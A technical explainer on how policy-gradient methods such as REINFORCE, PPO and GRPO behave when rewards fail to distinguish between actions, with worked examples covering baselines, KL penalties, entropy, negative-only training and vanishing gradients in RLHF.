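# What policy-gradient training does when rewards stop distinguishing between actions

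## How policy gradients use reward, and four ways a reward can fail to distinguish

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting its parameters so that actions with better scores become more likely. Researchers first developed them for small neural networks and later applied them to simulated robots and video games. Today they are a standard late stage in training large language models, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Training relies on differences between the scores of different actions. When every action earns the same score, or the scores are unrelated to the actions, training still runs, but its effect on the model depends on details that usually get little attention.

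A language model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one. The policy is the model viewed as this probability distribution. An action is what the program draws, which can mean a single token or the whole answer; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes both conventions as current. A rollout is one complete sampled answer, and the reward is the number a scorer gives it. Suppose the model answers the question eight times and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

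| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 408 | 398 | 418 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 384 | 398 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The REINFORCE update

The rule that turns these rewards into a change in the model goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. For a prompt $x$, a sampled answer $y$ and a reward $r$, the change in the parameters $\theta$ is

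$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $b$ is the baseline, which is zero for now. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely fastest. The reward multiplies this gradient, so a reward of 1 produces a step in that direction, a reward of 0 produces no step, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction.

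The rule does not compare one answer with another. A comparison emerges only on average, over many samples, and Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The rule also does not identify which part of an answer was good. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the rule multiplies the whole sum by one reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that, in reasoning, the decisive step in a solution therefore receives the same credit as the filler around it.

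Now let every answer earn the same reward $c$. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$= c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so no change of parameters can raise all of them together. Suppose a policy has only two answers, 408 with probability 0.8 and 398 with probability 0.2, and one parameter, the log-odds of 408, controls the split. Sampling 408 raises that parameter by 0.2 and sampling 398 lowers it by 0.8, with both amounts multiplied by $c$ and the learning rate. The smaller update happens four times as often, so the expected change is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero.

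The identity holds only on average, and any single sample in this example still moves the parameter. It also requires the samples to come from the same policy that the update changes. Lambert notes that large training systems break this condition slightly, because one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients, and small numerical differences between the two can leave a nonzero remainder.

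### Baseline and advantage

The same identity explains why a baseline is allowed. Subtracting a number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer changes the expected update by $b$ times zero, but it does change the noise. If the checker gave 101 for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one, the expected update would be the same as with 1 and 0, but individual updates would be about a hundred times larger and would mostly cancel. Subtracting 100 removes this extra noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether a rollout becomes more or less likely.

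Much of the difference between algorithms lies in how they estimate the baseline. Williams discussed a running average of past rewards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual choice for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

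$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the running example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group, so a GRPO update makes some sampled answers more likely and others less likely. The DeepSeekMath training run used groups of 64.

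The group mean depends on the sampled answer, because it includes that answer's own reward. The leave-one-out method removes this dependence by averaging only the other rewards, and Lambert shows that the result differs from plain reward-minus-mean only by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$. For a group of eight, the plain version gives seven eighths of the correct expected step, which is harmless. Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects, and it leaves the formula undefined when all the rewards are equal. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero in that case, while *OR Else* (2026) gives the formula with a small positive constant added to the denominator. Both versions give an advantage of zero when the rewards are exactly equal.

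### Clipping, the KL penalty and entropy

Sampling answers is expensive, so training programs often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. The correction is to weight each action by the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximize

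$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ at, say, 0.2. An action with a positive advantage stops receiving a push once it has become 20% more likely than it was, and an action with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

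Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio past the clip limit, but, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, it does not bound the ratio. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The DeepSeekMath run took only one step per batch, so clipping hardly affected it. Clipping also has no effect where the advantage is zero, because both terms of the minimum are then zero.

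A second restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy moves away. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, with a weight of 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run. Because GRPO's penalty does not pass through the advantage, it can pull the policy back towards the reference even when tied rewards make every advantage in the group zero. Under PPO, the penalty makes the total rewards of two rollouts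 differ even when the scorer gives both the same score. According to Lambert, many recent training runs on reasoning tasks have dropped the penalty.

Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define it over whole answers:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

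Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to the choice of each next token. A policy that gives eight answers equal probability has an entropy of about 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8). One that puts 99% on one answer and 1% on another has an entropy of about 0.06. Eight rollouts from the second policy will usually all give the same answer, so a group-based method has no different answers to compare.

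### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and that model scores the policy's rollouts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores rollouts with an automatic check instead. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise.

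A reward model tends to fail to distinguish between answers by giving them nearly equal scores. Exact ties are rare because its scale is continuous. A checker with only two possible marks produces exact ties very often.

### Four ways to fail

It is easy to confuse whether a reward depends on the answer at all with whether it happens to vary within the sampled group.

A constant reward is the same for every action. Suppose a fault in the checker makes it accept everything.

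| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 408 | 398 | 418 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 384 | 398 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More samples would not help, because every sample gets the same reward. With the group mean as baseline, a checker that always returned 0, or always −1, would also make every advantage zero. Without a baseline, or with one that lags behind the true average, the gradient is zero only in expectation, and each update still moves the model.

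In the nearly constant case, the reward depends only slightly on the answer. A reward model might give 0.71 to correct answers and 0.70 to the rest.

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 408 | 398 | 418 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 384 | 398 |
| Reward | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reward minus mean | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
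| GRPO advantage | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The reward variance, which measures how much the reward for one prompt varies across the policy's answers, is tiny. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean takes a step one hundredth as large as it did with the original checker. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so it computes the same advantages as it did for rewards of 1 and 0. This is useful if the gap of 0.01 reflects a real difference in quality, but GRPO gives the gap the same weight if it is an accident of the reward model. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the GRPO gradient shrinks along with the spread of the rewards, but their derivation leaves out the division. The advantages do shrink towards zero once the spread falls well below the small constant in the denominator. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because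 it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dropping it also reduces the weight on hard questions that only one or two rollouts solved.

In the third case, all the sampled attempts earn the same reward, although other possible attempts would earn a different one. If we replace the multiplication with a harder question that the model gets right one time in twenty, all eight attempts will fail in about two groups out of three, since 0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66.

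| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a zero-advantage group. A question that the model gets right nineteen times in twenty produces such groups just as often, with eight correct answers. A training program cannot distinguish the tie from a constant reward using the numbers alone, but here the checker works and another eight attempts might include a success. Averaged over many groups, reward-minus-mean still gives seven eighths of the true gradient, all of it from the groups that happen to contain a success.

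Finally, a random reward varies but is statistically independent of the answer. Chen and colleagues model it as a fair coin flip for each rollout.

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 408 | 398 | 418 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 384 | 398 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In this group, the coin flips gave all three correct answers the lower reward, so the update makes 408 less likely. The next eight flips may make it more likely again. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantages are symmetric around zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero, just as it is for a constant reward. But the advantages in a group are all zero only if all eight flips match, which happens on average once in 128 groups. In the other groups, the advantages are of ordinary size, because dividing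 by the standard deviation fixes their mean square at 1 whether the rewards come from a sound checker or a coin.

Whether a reward is informative therefore doesn't determine whether it changes the weights. The reward for the hard question is informative, but the eight failures leave the weights unchanged, apart from any KL penalty. The coin flips carry no information, yet they change the weights nearly every time. Even when the expected update is zero, the model may not end up where it began. The updates cancel on average for a fixed policy, but each one slightly changes the model that generates the next eight answers.

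## Constant reward without a baseline: why all-positive and all-negative rewards behave differently

Without a baseline, a constant reward gives an average update of zero, but each single update still moves the policy. A reward of +1 for every action makes the sampled action more likely, while a reward of −1 makes it less likely.

### A two-action example

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B through a softmax, which turns one score per action, called a logit, into probabilities:

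$$\pi(A)=\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

A starts with probability 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. Drawing A with reward $r$ adds $0.5 \times r \times 0.1 = 0.05r$ to A's logit and subtracts the same amount from B's. Drawing B subtracts $0.45r$ from A's logit and adds it to B's.

| Reward | Action drawn | How often | Change in A's logit | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | A | 90% | +0.05 | 0.909 |
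| +1 | B | 10% | −0.45 | 0.785 |
| −1 | A | 90% | −0.05 | 0.891 |
| −1 | B | 10% | +0.45 | 0.957 |

With a reward of +1, the mean change in A's logit is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0. With −1 every sign flips and the mean is again zero, and the same holds for B. (The mean probability of A does slip slightly, to about 0.896 and 0.897, because probability is a curved function of the logits.)

For any given draw, the update under −1 is the exact negative of the update under +1, so the two rewards also produce the same variance. They differ in how the update changes the probability of the next draw. Ten A's in a row raise the probability of A to 0.949 if the reward is +1 and lower it to 0.596 if the reward is −1. A frozen policy would draw ten A's in a row 35% of the time. That probability rises to 47% under +1, because each A makes another more likely, and falls to 13% under −1, because each A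 makes another less likely. The gap comes entirely from the policy changing between draws, so it shrinks as the step size does.

### Committal and non-committal behaviour

When every action earns the same reward, the baseline that gives the least noise is that reward. Using no baseline is therefore equivalent to setting the baseline one unit too low when the reward is +1, and one unit too high when it is −1. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares low and high baselines in problems where the rewards do differ. A low baseline leaves most advantages positive, so the policy tends to repeat what it just did, whatever its quality, which the paper calls committal behaviour. A high baseline leaves most advantages negative and makes the agent "second-guess itself", which the paper calls non-committal behaviour.

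Their main demonstration uses a three-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly picks one of three options with fixed payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy gave the best arm a probability under 1% and the worst arm about 88%. For each policy, they computed the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. Variance is quadratic in the baseline, so both shifts make the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the arm worth 0.7. With the higher one, all 15 reached the best arm, although sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the wrong arm, so noise alone cannot explain the outcome.

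A simpler test had two arms worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1. The advantages were then 2 and 1, so every draw reinforced itself, the better arm twice as strongly. Over 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm, with more failures at larger steps. Proposition 1 of the paper proves that for any fixed negative baseline $b$ and any fixed step size $\alpha$, the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever. If $\theta_0 \le 0$ is the starting log-odds of the better arm, that probability is at least

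$$(1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}.$$

If the policy starts with a 27% probability of choosing the better arm and the baseline is −1, the bound is about 1% at a step size of 0.1 and 55% at a step size of 1.

All of these results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. With a softmax policy, it adds $\alpha(r-b)/\pi(a)$ to the logit of the drawn action. The ordinary gradient adds $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$, which shrinks to zero as the action's probability approaches 1, while the natural gradient's update does not. For ordinary gradients on the two-armed problem, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy instead converges in probability to the better arm whatever the baseline. Convergence can still be very slow. In their three-armed experiments with ordinary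 gradients, some runs with the low baseline had not found the best arm when training ended.

The evidence is also more mixed outside bandits. In a small grid world of four rooms, policies trained with natural gradients lost entropy faster when the baseline was low, and the lowest baseline produced a policy that reached no goal. With ordinary gradients, the direction of a fixed-size shift made little difference. Direction did matter when shifts were scaled to match the size of the unshifted advantages, but in that case the high baseline kept entropy up and earned less reward.

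Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Suppose the program draws the same action $a$ at every step, and observe how fast the probability of everything else disappears. The committal rate is

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{s\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{s}\,[1-\pi_{\theta_t}(a)]<\infty\Big\}.$$

When a policy keeps sampling one action with a positive reward, the ordinary softmax gradient shrinks the total probability of the other actions like $1/t$, a rate of 1. That is slow enough that another action will eventually be sampled. The natural gradient shrinks this probability exponentially, an infinite rate, so the policy can lock onto one action and sample it forever. Mei and colleagues proved that guaranteed convergence to the best action requires a rate of at most 1 on every inferior action.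 The lock-in argument depends only on the repeated action's own reward being positive, so a natural-gradient policy that receives +1 for every action can lock onto any of them.

A low committal rate does not guarantee success either. If the baseline exceeds the best available reward, each natural-gradient update makes the sampled action less likely. The committal rate is then zero, but the policy will "wander" among the possible distributions without ever settling.

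The remedy is to subtract a baseline equal to the policy's current average reward. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), this is enough to make the natural gradient converge to the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates. When the reward is constant, the baseline equals the reward and the updates are zero.

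### When training produces mostly negative advantages

GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, including all-wrong groups, but with other baselines they may not. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) splits the update into an upward push on correct answers and a downward push on wrong ones. For rewards of 1 and 0, a solve rate $p$ and a constant baseline $C$, the two pushes have weights $(1-C)p$ and $C(1-p)$. With a baseline of 0.5 and a solve rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.05 and 0.45, so the downward push has 90% of the total weight.

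PPO can reach a similar state through its critic, the second network that predicts reward. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 and the reward then drops to 0 for every answer, perhaps because the checker broke. Every answer now has an advantage of −0.8. If the critic closes a tenth of the gap with each batch, the advantage is still about −0.28 after ten batches and −0.10 after twenty. During that time, the constant reward of zero acts like a penalty that is the same for every answer and shrinks with each batch.

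Decugis and colleagues expect a critic that overestimates the solve rate to inflate entropy and one that underestimates it to make entropy collapse. They did not test this with a critic. Their evidence comes from GRPO-style training, where they scaled the negative advantages up or down by a fixed factor. Giving failures more weight raised entropy, and giving successes more weight lowered it.

The cancellation can fail in large models. Penalizing one token slightly raises the logits of all the others, in proportion to their probabilities. For a very rare token, these increases average out to zero only if training occasionally samples the token and lowers its logit sharply, which may never happen in a single run. Under plain gradient descent, the increases are negligible. But most training programs use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so tiny but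 consistent increases become steps of ordinary size. If the net advantage is negative, the logits of thousands of tokens that the model never uses therefore rise together. This can broaden a policy that has become too narrow, but it can also erase what the model learned in earlier training.

A critic's error is rarely the same everywhere. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes two linked problems: the critic's target shifts whenever the policy changes, and the critic's errors can bias the policy's updates. The bias arises because PPO usually computes a token's advantage partly from the change in predicted value after that token, so an error that varies from token to token favours some tokens over others.

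Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, measured the opposite of the lagging critic's error. Their critic started as a copy of a reward model that had only scored finished answers, and it gave unfinished ones values that were too low. Predicted value therefore rose along each answer without justification, and the earliest tokens accumulated the largest positive advantages. Answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. Training the critic beforehand on a fixed policy, and changing how it learned from the final reward, raised the score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0. The second change also matters for lag, because under the common setting they criticize, only 0.6% of the final reward reaches the critic's target for a token 100 places earlier. In a long answer, the critic's values for early tokens would therefore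 be slow to reflect a fall in reward.

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reports experiments with simulated auctions, in which an agent that bids too low loses and earns zero. Once all the agent's bids lose, REINFORCE without a baseline stops updating the policy. A learned baseline or critic can keep the updates going, but they may not lead back to winning bids. The baseline did make training steadier in some runs where some bids still won. However, near one collapse of an agent trained with a critic, the critic's errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of winning and losing bids.

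The sign of a constant reward also matters when an older policy $\mu$ wrote the answers and the program does not correct for it. The expected update is then

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

When the samples come from an older version of the policy, a constant positive reward moves the policy towards that version, and a constant negative reward moves it away with no stopping point. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same point about baselines. A baseline doesn't change the expected update on fresh samples, but on old samples a negative baseline keeps the policy close to the one that produced them.

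### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used negative updates on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, with a reward of −1. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

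| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model trained only on its mistakes nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept the base model's full range on MATH. Its entropy stayed close to the base model's, while training only on correct answers made entropy fall quickly. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the test has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

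Leaving out the correct answers amounts to giving them a reward of 0 while wrong answers get −1, so the reward is not constant and still differs between right and wrong answers. Each reward is exactly one less than in the other version, which gives 1 and 0. On fresh samples, the two versions therefore have the same expected update and differ only in their baseline, which makes the experiment similar to the bandit comparison but at a larger scale. The differences in the table must come from finite samples, the reuse of batches and the optimizer.

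Zhu and colleagues attribute the success to how penalties redistribute probability. Penalizing a wrong token shifts its probability to the alternatives in proportion to what the model already gave them, so a model with good second choices improves even though no correct answer is reinforced. These penalties also stop once the model stops making mistakes, whereas a constant penalty continues because it applies to correct answers too.

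Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result did not hold for all of them. Training on wrong answers alone improved the reward on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than training on both kinds. The same training damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it made the reward fluctuate without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters, as we would expect if penalties keep moving probability onto tokens the model rarely uses. When trained on correct answers alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the answer without working it out.

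Penalizing wrong answers can also hold down the likelihood of correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update per question and measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. For some questions it hardly rose or even fell, typically where a wrong answer shared most of its steps with a correct one. Removing the penalties produced larger gains in likelihood on many questions, but full training without them scored 1.3% lower on average than GRPO. Decugis and colleagues recommend balancing the weight on successes and failures at first, and increasing the weight on failures only if entropy collapses.

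### A penalty for every step

A designer who wants fast solutions may charge a small penalty for every step. This looks like a constant negative reward, and within one step it is, since every action costs the same. An episode's total, however, depends on its length $T$, and the policy's actions determine the length. With a penalty of $c$ per step and no other reward, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-cT\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[T].$$

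The policy learns to finish sooner, by whatever means the environment allows. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.001 per token. A full solution takes 800 tokens and succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 on average. A ten-token reply that is always wrong earns −0.01. The full solution earns more only if it succeeds more than 79% of the time, and below that training favours the short reply.

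A baseline does not remove the incentive to end episodes early that a per-step penalty creates. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, if a 200-token answer and an 800-token answer both fail, their totals are −0.2 and −0.8, and subtracting the mean leaves advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. The total penalty is constant only when every episode has the same length. A positive reward per step reverses the incentive, so the policy learns to prolong episodes.

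## Nearly constant reward: vanishing gradients and reward saturation in RLHF

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same reward, but it can give nearly the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write. The average update can then be so small that training makes almost no progress. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves an upper bound on the size of this update.

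### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the expected reward for one prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let $s(x;\theta)$ be the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers, which is the square root of the reward variance. The theorem states that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,s(x;\theta)^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can move the model's logits, taken at the partial answer where this sensitivity is greatest. The reward affects the bound only through $s$. If $s$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The bound does not depend on the expected reward. With $L$, $\gamma$ and $s$ equal, it is the same for a policy whose answers all earn about −0.9 as for one whose answers all earn about 0.9, although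 the first has far more to learn.

The proof divides the answers into those whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the mean and the outliers. Those near the mean contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the outliers to $s^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma s^2/c^2$. Choosing $c=s^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $s^{2/3}$, and their sum is $6L\gamma s^{2/3}$.

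The baseline identity gives a shorter argument and a tighter limit. Subtracting $V$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the gradient of an answer's log-probability is never longer than $2L\gamma$, so

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(r-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\big\| \le 2L\gamma\,\mathbb{E}|r-V| \le 2L\gamma\,s.$$

Both limits are loose in practice. For a 500-token answer with $\gamma=1$ and $s=0.01$, the tighter one still allows a gradient of length 10. The limits prove that the gradient must vanish as the spread goes to zero, but only experiments can show whether this slows real training.

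The argument depends on the softmax. Suppose one answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and the policy gives the good answer a probability $p$ of 0.001. If $p$ were the parameter, the expected reward would rise with slope 1 however small $p$ was. With a softmax, the natural parameter is the log-odds of the good answer, and the slope is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. In this example, the slope equals the reward variance.

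Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate supplied answers, avoids this problem because it raises the log-probability of the supplied answer directly. In the same example, its slope is $1-p$, or 0.999. SFT gives a supplied answer full weight however unlikely the model was to write it, whereas a policy gradient weights each answer by its probability under the policy. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy gradient needs to learn a correct label grows at least as fast as $1/s^2$, with $s$ measured at the start of training. For supervised training, it grows no faster than $\log(1/s)$.

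PPO has the same limit at the start of each round of updates, when the gradient of its clipped objective equals the ordinary policy gradient. Adam does not remove the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a small reward spread still contributes almost nothing next to prompts with a large one. If every prompt had a small spread, Adam would enlarge both the steps and the sampling noise in them.

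### Experiments on small language models

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, a noticeable share of prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage of text, but the pretrained model often continued the text instead, so nearly all its outputs received the same low score.

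PPO changed the average reward less on prompts whose rewards initially had a low spread than on others. On NarrativeQA, a prompt's initial reward spread correlated at 0.48 with the change in its average reward under PPO, compared with 0.05 under supervised training. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where most low-spread prompts already scored well, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

The obvious remedies did not help. The table shows the average reward on NarrativeQA's training prompts, using the best of three settings for each remedy.

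| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| PPO with a higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| PPO with a higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| PPO with a bonus for entropy | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution equally. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus spreads probability over a huge number of possible texts, few of which answer the question. The supervised phase could be short. After supervised training with 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the labelled inputs, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

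The policy may have failed in these experiments because it never sampled a good answer, rather than because the gradients were small. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each input, then rewarded one label with 1 and all others with −1. When the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned, training with exact gradients and Adam failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. Small gradients can therefore stall learning even without sampling error.

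The GRUE failures are now mainly of historical interest, because RLHF normally starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and rarely ignores the question. But the reward model can still score different answers too close together.

### Why an accurate reward model can slow training down

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, while the reward variance depends on it. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy, so it depends on both the reward model and the policy.

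Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, from A (best) to D (worst), and two reward models, P and Q, both rank them correctly. Early in training the policy mostly produces C and D, and later mostly A and B.

| Answer | Score from P | Score from Q | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% | 49% |
| B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1% | 49% |
| C | 0.96 | 0.02 | 49% | 1% |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49% | 1% |

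For the early policy, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.48 under P and 0.10 under Q. If each answer has its own logit, the expected update raises the log-odds of C over D by 0.47 times the learning rate under P and 0.0098 times the learning rate under Q. Training under P therefore shifts the policy from D to C 48 times as fast as training under Q. For the later policy, the values for P and Q swap, and training under Q shifts the policy from B to A 48 times as fast.

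GRPO would remove much of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. About 85% of groups of eight answers from the later policy contain only A and B, and in those groups P's gap of 0.02 would produce normal-sized advantages.

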